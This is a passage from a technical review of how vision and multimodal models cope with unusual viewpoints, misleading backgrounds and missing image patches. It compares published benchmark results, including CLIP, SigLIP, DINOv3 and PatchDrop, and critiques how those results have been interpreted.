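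Abbas and Deny's results also suggest that data size was not the only cause of Noisy Student's success. The best version had 480 million parameters. A version with 66 million, trained on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on less data. SWAG had more parameters than either version and was trained on 12 times as many images, but it did not beat the best Noisy Student. Noisy Student's training included random rotations and shears of the whole image, whereas SWAG's used only crops and mirror images. Rotating an image does not show new sides of an object, such as the underside of a chair, but it may help models recognize objects that have rolled sideways.

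Ordinary changes of viewpoint seem to cause much less trouble than these renders. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on CO3D, a collection of videos made by people walking around real objects. Walking around a parked bicycle, for example, shows many sides of it but never shows it upside down. On frames from ten classes, networks scored 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes. Four networks trained on very large datasets, including two versions of CLIP, had almost no drop.

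### People and multimodal models on the same images

Ollikka and colleagues gave the two-choice test to 24 people and to several models that handle both images and text. Half the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering pattern immediately followed each image to interrupt further processing. All 24 people later repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per image.

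| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognized the objects just as accurately when they were turned. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks. The people who had no time limit had already seen the same images briefly, but Ollikka and colleagues expect this to have helped very little.

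Similar accuracy does not mean similar mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues compared the pattern of right and wrong answers using *error consistency*,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two viewers each get 70% of the images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the images (0.7² + 0.3²). If the actual figure is 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. By this measure, the networks' mistakes were more similar to each other than to those of people who had 40 milliseconds.

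The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people mostly recognized it. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly tended to choose "lampshade", while the networks identified it correctly. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on detail, while people with little time rely on overall structure. This would fit a shortcut explanation, but they base the suggestion on a handful of examples and say that a proper test would have to vary texture and shape separately.

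The two Gemini models recognized objects in unusual poses nearly as well as people with unlimited time. They may have used the two offered answers to reconsider what the image showed, as a person can, or they may have learned from different data. SigLIP's result weakens the first explanation as a general account of multimodal models. SigLIP encodes the image without seeing the answers and then picks the closer label, so it cannot reconsider the image, yet it scored almost the same as GPT-4o. Ollikka and colleagues could not vary Gemini's size or training data, so Gemini's success supports the accuracy claim but does not show which kind of scale was responsible.

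The models' scores also depend partly on how well they followed instructions. A reply that named neither option counted as wrong, which might help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on rotated objects, below chance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later models may do better, but the images have been public since then, so a high score could partly reflect training on them.

### Views that leave little to recognise

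Some views are hard because they show very little of the object. A framed picture seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, call this an *accidental* viewpoint, where the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its 3D structure.

They looked for difficult views by measuring how sharply an encoder's output changes when the camera moves slightly. If f(v) is the output vector for view v, then

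instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over the neighbouring views u,

where d is the cosine distance between two vectors. They labelled the most unstable 3% of views as unstable and the rest as stable. They then sorted the unstable views into two clusters by their output vectors. The tighter cluster mostly contained accidental views, and they treated the other as unusual views, such as a cushion from an uncommon angle.

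The tests covered nine models, using renders of household products and real video frames from CO3D. These are the results for CLIP and SigLIP.

| Images | Model and score | Stable | Unusual | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | CLIP, zero-shot, top five guesses | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Products | CLIP, linear probe | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| Products | SigLIP, linear probe | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
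| CO3D | CLIP, zero-shot, first guess | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| CO3D | CLIP, linear probe | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| CO3D | SigLIP, linear probe | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

SigLIP was trained on a larger dataset than CLIP and, in this comparison, is also a larger model. When tested with a probe, its performance barely drops on unusual views in CO3D but still drops by about 19 points on accidental ones. This suggests a limit to how much scale can help when the image lacks the information needed to recognize the object.

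CLIP's results on the product renders complicate that reading. Zero-shot CLIP had the right class in its top five guesses for only 3.0% of accidental views, yet a probe on the same encoder classified 63.2% of them correctly on its first guess. The probe had trained on views of other objects from the same product collection, so it could learn which products are common and that a thin vertical line often means wall art. CLIP's output evidently contained information about these views that zero-shot matching to class names did not use, so missing evidence does not explain all of the zero-shot loss.

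The groups are based on each encoder's output, so they contain different images for different models. On average, two models' sets of accidental views overlapped by 52% (the images in both sets divided by the images in either), but their sets of unusual views overlapped by only 12%. The table therefore can't be used to rank CLIP and SigLIP on equally difficult views. The unusual group in CO3D also includes blurred frames, and the accidental group includes temporarily blocked objects, so neither measures pose alone.

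### Teaching models about pose directly

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether showing objects in more poses during fine-tuning would close the gap. When the training objects appeared only in their usual pose, fine-tuned CLIP recognised about 31% of new objects in changed poses. When 95% of the training objects also appeared in varied poses, accuracy on changed poses rose to 68.5%. This closed most of the gap, but partly because accuracy on objects in their usual pose fell to 72.2%.

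The benefit did not spread well between classes. In another experiment, only half of the classes included objects in varied poses. Averaged across models, the classes without variation had a pose gap of about 60 points, larger than when no class had any variation. Among these classes, only those very similar to the varied ones benefited. If the same holds in pretraining, web photographs of overturned chairs may do little to help models recognize overturned lawnmowers.

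*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tried targeted training on many more classes. Its dataset has 4.6 million captioned views of nearly 100,000 objects in about 1,600 categories, drawn from renders and real video frames. The captions were written by a language model with image input, which was given the correct category in its prompt because it too misidentified objects from odd angles.

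They then fine-tuned several CLIP-style models on these views and on ImageNet, training only a small set of weights added to the image encoder. They also added a second loss to CLIP's usual one. For each object, this loss pulls the most distant view vectors towards a weighted average of the vectors for all its views.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after this tuning. ImageNet-V+ contains renders from difficult viewpoints, and the next column gives the average accuracy across it and three other viewpoint tests. ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, tests a skill that the tuning did not target.

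| Model | ImageNet-V+ | Four viewpoint tests | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 37.1% → 59.5% | 42.8% → 52.4% | 61.0% → 50.3% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 53.2% → 69.8% | 53.4% → 62.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 66.4% → 75.4% | 62.7% → 64.5% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

On ImageNet-V+, the tuned OpenCLIP B/32 beats the untuned L/14, which has nearly three times as many parameters (428 million against 151 million). Averaged over all four viewpoint tests, the two are almost level. Targeted training helped with viewpoint about as much as a large increase in model size did, but it lowered the score on renditions by nearly 11 points.

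The gain is much smaller for MetaCLIP L/14, the model that was best before tuning. It improves by 9.0 points on ImageNet-V+ but only 1.8 on average, because it gets slightly worse on two of the other three tests. Some of the renders used for tuning came from IM3D, which was introduced in the same earlier work as ImageNet-V+, so ImageNet-V+ may resemble the tuning data more than the other tests do. When Ruan and colleagues put a tuned CLIP encoder into LLaVA, the share of captions naming the right category rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on the ImageNet-V+ renders, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on real photographs of unusual poses.

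Extra views alone account for less than a third of the improvement in OpenCLIP L/14. Fine-tuning it on the same data with only the usual caption loss raised the four-test average by 2.6 points. Adding a module that transforms image vectors brought the gain to 4.1, and adding the second loss brought it to 8.9. Training with the information that two images show the same object helped more than training on both images with captions alone. Ordinary web training rarely provides that information, which may be one reason adding more web data helps so little with changes in pose.

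### Naming an object and matching its parts

A model can name a mug from every side yet fail to match a point on its handle between two views. In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, the Perception Encoder had the best linear-probe results on ObjectNet but recovered only 39.9% of the matches between points on an object across views, compared with 60.1% for DINOv2 and 64.4% for DINOv3.

The two tests use different parts of an encoder's output. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each one. A classifier needs a summary of the whole image, while point matching compares individual patches. As a simplified example, suppose that the vector for patch i of a chair is

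c + pᵢ,

where c means "chair" and is the same for every patch, and pᵢ identifies the part of the chair, such as the left front leg.

Real encoders lie between two extremes. If every pᵢ is zero, averaging the patches gives c, which is enough to recognise a chair from any angle. But every chair patch in the second view then matches a given patch in the first equally well, so point matching is no better than guessing. If c is zero and each pᵢ is distinctive, the encoder can match a leg to the same leg across views without representing what kind of object it belongs to.

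A caption loss compares one summary vector per image with the text, so it doesn't directly train an encoder to distinguish the left leg from the right. DINOv3's training, by contrast, includes a step that preserves the pattern of similarities between patches, which is more directly useful for matching.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, found a similar separation in a different task. They stored labelled patches from one or more camera angles, then labelled each patch of a new view using its 30 nearest stored neighbours, without further training. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines of 15 kinds of object and the background. In the easiest setting, the stored views came from four angles between 0 and 90 degrees. In the hardest, they came only from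 0 degrees, and the test views were up to 90 degrees away.

| Encoder | Four stored angles | One stored angle | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.054 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 0.083 |

All four encoders are fairly small and similar in size. At this size, SigLIP 2 is far better than CLIP at zero-shot recognition on ObjectNet but much worse on this task. Most of the deficit is already present with four stored angles, so it comes mainly from patch vectors that are less useful for outlining objects and only partly from the change of view. The task also differs from exact point matching, because a patch from a sofa's left arm can get its label from the right arm and still count as correct.

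The Perception Encoder and DINOv3 recognise ObjectNet's turned objects almost equally well, but they suit different tasks. A robot that only has to report whether a mug is on the table would do well with the Perception Encoder. If it has to pick the mug up by its handle after moving to the other side of the table, it would do better with DINOv3's patch vectors.

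## Background: recognition when the scene misleads

Background is easier to test on its own than viewpoint because researchers can change it without changing how the object looks. For example, they can cut a dog out of one photograph, paste it onto a picture of the sea, and check whether a model now calls it a seal. The background label in ImageNet-X is less precise because it covers harmless changes of scene as well as misleading ones.

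### Pasting objects into other scenes

Xiao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal* (2020). It groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories, such as dog and bird, and is used to test models on objects with swapped backgrounds. In the "mixed random" version, the new background comes from a photograph of a different category. These images are harder because the scene suggests the wrong answer and the pasting leaves odd edges and lighting. The "mixed same" version serves as a control. Its backgrounds come from other photographs of the object's own category, so it has the pasted edges without the misleading scene.

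Suppose a model scores 96% on the original photographs, 90% on the same-category version and 78% on the random version (invented numbers). Pasting lowers accuracy by 6 points, and misleading scenes lower it by another 12, which is the background gap. Measuring the gap from the original photographs would give 18 points and overstate the effect of background by half.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested two of OpenAI's CLIP encoders zero-shot on the random version. The ResNet-50 encoder scored 81.1% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 91.9%. The larger encoder made fewer than half as many mistakes, but this could be because it is less sensitive to backgrounds or just because it is better at recognising objects.

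To separate these, they also tested the encoders with the background removed. A segmentation model outlined the objects in each image, and they kept one outlined region, painted everything else grey and enlarged what was left. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points to 85.6% for ResNet-50 and by 3.3 points to 95.2% for ViT-L/14. The larger encoder, ViT-L/14, still led by 9.6 points, down from 10.8, so most of its original lead came from recognising the objects better.

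Even those gains are probably overstated, because the method chose the region that gave the true class its highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. When it instead chose the region with the most certain predictions across five CLIP models, ViT-L/14 scored 88.6%, lower than on the full images.

On other test sets the background matters far more. The generated background images in ImageNet-D show scenes such as plates in a swimming pool. ViT-L/14 scored 17.6% on these images. Painting the background grey raised its score to 60.4%, even when the method chose the region without using the true class. The same encoder can appear to rely on backgrounds heavily or hardly at all, depending on which ones the test contains.

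### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a simpler test in which the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with either kind placed on a picture of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports these zero-shot results for OpenAI's CLIP.

| | On water | On land | Loss on the misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
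| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 points |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% | 8.6 points |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, here 70.1%. If the groups were equal in size, overall accuracy would be 87.0%, which would not show that the model misclassifies about 30% of waterbirds on land. Which type of bird the background affects more also depends on the measure. The accuracy gap between backgrounds is about twice as large for waterbirds, but the error rate rises more than tenfold for landbirds (from 0.9% to 9.5%) and 2.6 times for waterbirds.

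Worst-group accuracy depends both on how much a model relies on the background and on whether it generally favours one answer. This model favours "landbird", since it is more accurate on landbirds than on waterbirds whatever the background. Suppose that new class descriptions made it answer "waterbird" slightly more often, so that it scored 80% on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy would rise by 10 points, although the background might influence the model just as much as before.

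Ranasinghe and colleagues found that their results varied substantially with the wording of the class descriptions. They also used an unusual procedure that classifies each location in the image and ignores those that look like background. Rubinstein and colleagues instead compared each image with the name of every bird species in the set and checked whether the closest species was a waterbird. They report a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for ViT-L/14 and 72.9% for ResNet-50. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report only 31.5% for CLIP. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, which reached 70.6% with a prompt telling it to ignore the background.

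Published CLIP scores on one small dataset thus range from 31.5% to 83.6%. A trend line through scores from different papers would mostly reflect differences in procedure. Comparisons within a single paper are safer. In Rubinstein's paper, the larger encoder does better, as it did on ImageNet-9.

Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP model on 12 million image-caption pairs, and it lost about 32 points on misleading backgrounds for both kinds of bird. OpenAI's version, trained on 400 million pairs, lost 18.2 points on one and 8.6 on the other. But a modified model called CLIPpy, trained on the same 12 million pairs, lost only 2.0 points on waterbirds and 4.1 on landbirds. Its ImageNet accuracy was about the same as that of their ordinary CLIP model (45.3% against 46.0%), so better general recognition can't explain the difference.

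CLIPpy differs from ordinary CLIP in two main ways. It starts from pretrained image and text encoders, and it summarises an image by taking each feature's highest value across all locations. When each location is classified separately, an ordinary CLIP encoder tends to predict "bird" across the whole picture, including the water, while CLIPpy mostly predicts "bird" where the bird is. This procedure was designed to exploit CLIPpy's ability to locate objects, so the comparison favours CLIPpy, and ordinary zero-shot classification has no step that discards the background. Still, the result suggests that changing how the encoder combines information from different parts of an image can help as much as training on 33 times more data.

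Roder and Schweighofer show how much data composition can affect accuracy when the classifier's size stays fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds' own training set of 4,795 images, of which only 240 show a bird on the misleading background. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. When they left out those 240 images, it fell to 33.4%. They then cut the birds out of the remaining images, filled in the holes and pasted the birds onto one another's backgrounds, which raised worst-group accuracy to about 92%. The result shows that a small number of counterexamples can greatly improve accuracy, though web collections are far messier and have no cue that agrees with the label in every image.

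### Animals in unusual places

With enough real photographs, researchers can test the effect of backgrounds without pasting images together. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. The common group shows animals against typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and the counter group shows them against less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt.

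*Concept Regions Matter* points out that the split between the halves was based on CLIP's own accuracy. This makes the set good for exposing CLIP's cues, which may differ from those that ImageNet-trained models use, but poor for comparing the two kinds of model. If a CLIP model and an ImageNet model were equally sensitive to backgrounds but made mistakes on different ones, a test built from the backgrounds CLIP gets wrong would show a larger drop for CLIP. A fair comparison would need a second set built in the same way from the ImageNet model's failures.

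OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 15.0 points lower on the counter half than on the common half. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that the halves differ in more than background. If the background caused the whole drop, they argue, removing it should close the gap. With the animals cut out and placed on grey, the gap was still 8.5 points. By this estimate, a little under half of the drop depends on the background, and the rest comes from other things that make the counter photographs harder.

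The evidence supports the objection well, but not the exact split. An animal in an unusual setting may be harder to cut out cleanly, which would leave some of the gap in place. Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the gap narrowed only from 17.0 to 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input. That result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

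In the grey-background test on other CLIP-style models, the gap was about the same with or without the background. It was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a filtered web collection, and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN's 5 billion pairs. The DataComp model has the same design as OpenAI's, so its training is the more likely reason that removing these backgrounds makes so little difference. If so, changing the training data may reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds, although a model that doesn't rely on the backgrounds in CounterAnimal could still rely on others.

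*Concept Regions Matter* raises a similar objection without removing the background. It estimates which part of the image produced each wrong answer. The method has four steps.

1. Group the encoder's patch vectors into clusters of similar patches, such as "bird" or "water".
2. For each cluster k, stop the encoder's summary vector from drawing on those patches, in every layer.
3. Record how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls, Δsₖ = s − sₖ, where s is the similarity before the change and sₖ the similarity after it.
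4. Turn these falls into a map of the image and compare it with an outline of the object. If the important regions lie mainly outside the outline, the error counts as background-driven.

For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the method classified 6.2% of the errors in the common half and 7.3% of those in the counter half as background-driven. The model got 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter photographs wrong, so it made background-driven errors on 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the counter photographs. These errors would then account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy, compared with 6.5 of 15.0 points in Rubinstein's test.

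The encoders differ, but the method also probably undercounts errors caused by the background, because a background can also help. In one of the method's examples, CLIP correctly names a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, because of the surrounding water. If the same bird were photographed on dry ground, the model would have only its plumage to identify it by and might confuse it with a similar species. The method would count that error as a confusion between similar birds, even though the missing water caused it.

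### Counting background-driven errors

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a larger test that varies backgrounds. It starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which gives 33,000 images. Eleven altered versions of each image, including flips, rotations and versions with a smaller object, bring the total to 396,000.

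CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 23.8 points lower on average with the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Several classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. Some of the loss may come from the editing, since the comparison is with unedited photographs.

The paper compares 18 CLIP-style models and reports background-driven errors as a share of each model's errors. That share can rise even if the number of such errors stays the same, because a larger model may make fewer errors of other kinds. The last two columns below therefore show background-driven errors as a share of all images, calculated by multiplying the reported share by the model's error rate.

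| Training data | Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Share of all images | Share of all images, object shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI, 400 million | L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| DataComp, 1 billion | B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| DataComp, 1 billion | L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
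| LAION, 2 billion | L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| LAION, 2 billion | H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| LAION, 2 billion | bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |

When the object is at normal size, larger encoders make fewer mistakes overall but about as many background-driven ones. On LAION, going from L/14 to bigG/14 adds 1.9 points of accuracy but leaves background-driven errors at 6.8% of images. These errors are three to four times as common when the object is small. Larger encoders make somewhat fewer of them in that case, but background still seems to account for a mistake on about one image in five.

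Patch size appears to matter more than the number of parameters. When the object was shrunk, the background caused 50.7% of the errors made by DataComp's B/32 encoder, against 30.5% for its B/16. The B/32 divides its input into 64 patches and the B/16 into 196, so in the B/32 a small object may share all its patches with the background.

The paper credits curated training data with reducing background reliance, but its figures support this only weakly. Among the L/14 encoders at the same resolution, the share of errors driven by the background ranges from 15.7% for those trained on the two filtered collections, DataComp and DFN, to 17.1% for OpenAI's. One SigLIP 2 encoder has one of the highest accuracies on new backgrounds (63.3%), but the background drives 25.3% of its errors. How errors are classified also depends on whether the map correctly shows what the encoder used, and on a cut-off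 between object and background.

### Does a larger model do worse when the scene conflicts?

COVAR suggests that larger models keep much of their reliance on the background. Sarridis and colleagues go further and claim that scaling up lowers worst-group accuracy. They studied 194 models on two datasets. UrbanCars shows city and country cars in matching or conflicting surroundings. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blonde hair from other colours, with gender as the shortcut cue. The rank correlations below measure how consistently accuracy rises with model size. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by size and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

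| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues interpret the fall from left to right as a sign that increasing model size stops helping once a test contains several shortcuts. But CelebA and UrbanCars differ in much more than the number of shortcuts, since one has portraits and the other has cars pasted onto backgrounds. Splitting UrbanCars by which cue conflicts with the car gives better evidence.

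| | Both cues agree | Background conflicts | Nearby object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Data size | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A conflicting background barely weakens the relationship between model size and accuracy. Most of the weakening comes with a conflicting nearby object. Larger models tend to classify a country car on a city street better than smaller models do, but this is much less true of a country car next to a traffic light. The near-zero correlation for worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the effect of background alone. These are rank correlations, so they don't measure how many points larger models gain or indicate whether their background gap is smaller.

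The claim that size does harm rests on the average fall of 4.2 points across 26 comparisons. The comparisons come from just 29 models in 11 groups, because Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair within a group. When a group has three sizes, with scores a, b and c, the three differences add up to

(b − a) + (c − a) + (c − b) = 2(c − a).

The middle model cancels out, and the difference between the smallest and largest models counts twice. In a group with two sizes, the difference counts once. So the average is based on 11 differences with unequal weights, and several of those come from the same family at different image resolutions.

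A comparison of only the smallest and largest model in each model group shows worst-group accuracy rising with size in four groups, falling in six and staying the same in one. The average change is −10.8 points, which looks worse for large models than the published figure, but the result depends heavily on the model family.

| Family | Groups | Smallest to largest | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
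| SigLIP and SigLIP 2 | 5 | 5 fall | −14.9 points (9 pairs) |
| Other CLIP-style models | 6 | 4 rise, 1 unchanged, 1 falls | +1.5 points (17 pairs) |

SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which share a training dataset, account for the entire average fall. In the other families, the largest model usually beats the smallest by 6 to 8 points, but in one family it scores 45.6 points lower.

Swings of that size are common in these results and have little to do with model size. Of two models trained on MetaCLIP 2's data, the smaller, H, scored 46.1% at 224 pixels and 76.8% at 378, while the larger, bigG, fell from 52.0% to 31.2%. Sampling error can't explain these changes. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 images per group and a sampling error of about 3 points.

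A likelier explanation is the problem that Waterbirds illustrates. UrbanCars has only two answers, so a small change in a model's preference for one of them can greatly change its accuracy on the worst group. The wording of the class descriptions adds to the problem. Sarridis and colleagues described city cars as "compact", "sports" and "sedan", and country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of specific car models and report 87.2% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The best of the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues tested scored 86.4%, and the OpenAI-trained models among them averaged 48.7%. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their test with 80 different sentence templates, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, but in their main results they report a correlation of 0.19, for image resolution, as statistically significant.

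Their argument for data also needs qualifying. Models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection released in several sizes, show where the correlation with data size may come from.

| CommonPool size | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Worst-group accuracy rises with training data up to a billion pairs and then levels off, while ImageNet accuracy rises another 20.7 points. These figures are averages over models that also differ in other ways. Still, much of the correlation could reflect the low scores of models trained on too little data to recognise cars at all.

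Sarridis and colleagues credit curation alone for the 25-point gap between models trained on DFNDR-2B (78.7%) and models trained on unfiltered CommonCrawl data (54.1%). But filtering alone doesn't seem to produce a gap that large. DFNDR-2B also adds extra training signals to the filtered pairs, and it was introduced with MobileCLIP2, a model family with its own architecture. Models trained on DFN-2B, a filtered collection without those additions, average 62.8%, almost the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2%). Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of the CommonPool data, average 62.0%, the same as those trained on unfiltered CommonPool-1B.

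The claim that larger models are generally worse on the worst group therefore fails, because it depends on two related model families and one set of class descriptions. The weaker claim, that a larger or more accurate model can't be assumed to do better, has good support. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy, 83.0% and 83.1%, scored 31.2% and 86.4% on their worst groups. Someone choosing a model to sort vehicles from street cameras would learn almost nothing from its ImageNet score or parameter count about how it handles a pickup truck in a city centre. UrbanCars images are composites, so even a good score on them would need checking on real photographs of trucks in cities.

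## Occlusion: missing patches and real obstructions

Occlusion is harder to isolate than background because covering part of an object removes information and also adds something new. A tree in front of a pickup truck hides part of the truck and adds bark, leaves and a false outline where the tree trunk crosses the door. Many experiments simplify the problem by blanking out pieces of the image.

### How a transformer handles missing patches

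With 16-pixel patches, a vision transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and then updates every vector using information from the others. This updating step is called *self-attention*. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors of length d computed from the two patches, and the sum runs over all patches l.

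These weights depend on what the patches contain, so a trained model can give blank ones very little weight. Suppose half of the 196 patches are blank, and qᵢ·kⱼ / √d is 3 higher for every visible patch than for every blank one. Each visible patch then gets about 20 times the weight of a blank one (e³ ≈ 20), and all 98 blank patches together get less than 5% of the total weight. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it has no such mechanism, and a filter at the border of a blank square responds as it would to any other sharp edge.

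Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested this tolerance with a method called PatchDrop, which paints chosen patches black. It has three versions:

- Random PatchDrop removes patches at random.
- Salient PatchDrop removes the patches with the most foreground information.
- Non-salient PatchDrop removes the patches with the least.

The last two use DINO's attention to locate the foreground. Their percentages refer to foreground information rather than area, and half of that information may be in a tenth of the pixels.

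The main comparison is between ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. With half the patches removed at random, DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% removed, the larger DeiT-B scored 37%. Transformers also did much better in the salient and non-salient tests. At the 50% settings, DeiT-B fell from 81.7% on whole images to 75.5% in the random test and to 68.1% and 71.3% in the other two. The caption with these figures seems to have the salient and non-salient tests swapped.

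Missing information can't be the main reason for ResNet-50's collapse. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 frame. About two thirds of the frame was black, but nothing covered the object. ResNet-50 scored 5.4% and DeiT-S 62.9%. They also set random parts of ResNet-50's internal features to zero. Accuracy was still 73.6% when they removed 75% of the features just before the final averaging step. Removing 25% at the input to the first main block cut it to 0.14%. ResNet-50 can evidently classify an image from a fraction of its final features, but gaps in its early features disrupt every later feature computed from them.

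The transformers don't seem to use the positions of the remaining patches to reconstruct what is missing. Shuffling the patches hurt them less than it hurt convolutional networks, and a version without position encodings still did reasonably well. In the later layers, attention concentrated on the visible parts of the image.

### Architecture, augmentation and pretraining

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in training as well as architecture. DeiT's training used heavy augmentation, including random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle of a training image and so exposes the model to something like PatchDrop.

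Architecture itself contributes some tolerance to missing patches. The best control comes from models trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but have their textures replaced. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models on it without augmentation, and these models tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. In the ordinary ImageNet comparison, even the smallest DeiT beat all three versions of RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network than ResNet-50.

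Training may also matter. Black squares that line up with a transformer's grid leave each patch either intact or completely blank. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the squares slightly, most transformers kept their lead over convolutional networks, but ViT-L's accuracy dropped noticeably. ViT-L has over 300 million parameters, far more than the DeiT models, but was trained without their heavy augmentation. The researchers suggest that either difference could be responsible. With much larger squares, on a four-by-four grid, the transformers' lead shrank considerably, probably because a few big squares can hide everything distinctive about an object.

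The experiments did not vary the amount of pretraining data. However, the DeiT models were trained only on ImageNet, so a model does not need web-scale data to tolerate blank patches.

### Missing patches in multimodal models

*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2024) applies the three PatchDrop tests to three LLaVA models. With 50% to 70% of the patches missing, the models could still answer some questions about AI2D, a set of labelled diagrams. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tolerance of LLaVA's transformer encoder carries over to the whole model. They show the scores only in a chart, and note that the questions are multiple-choice, so a preference for certain options could keep accuracy up.

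Another of their experiments gives a further reason for caution. They replaced the pictures in MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, with generated lookalikes that lacked the original numbers and formulas. LLaVA-1.5's score dropped only from 24.7% to 22.9%, and a model that uses the picture so little will not lose much when half of it is missing. LLaVA-OneVision, the strongest of the three, fell from 61.8% to 37.0%. It depends much more on the picture, so it is a better subject for tests of missing patches. The tolerance probably carries over in part, but these results don't show how much.

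### What a real occluder adds

A suitcase in front of a cat can mislead a model in a way that a black square can't. The suitcase has its own edges, texture and name, so a model that answers "suitcase" instead of "cat" has still correctly identified an object in the image.

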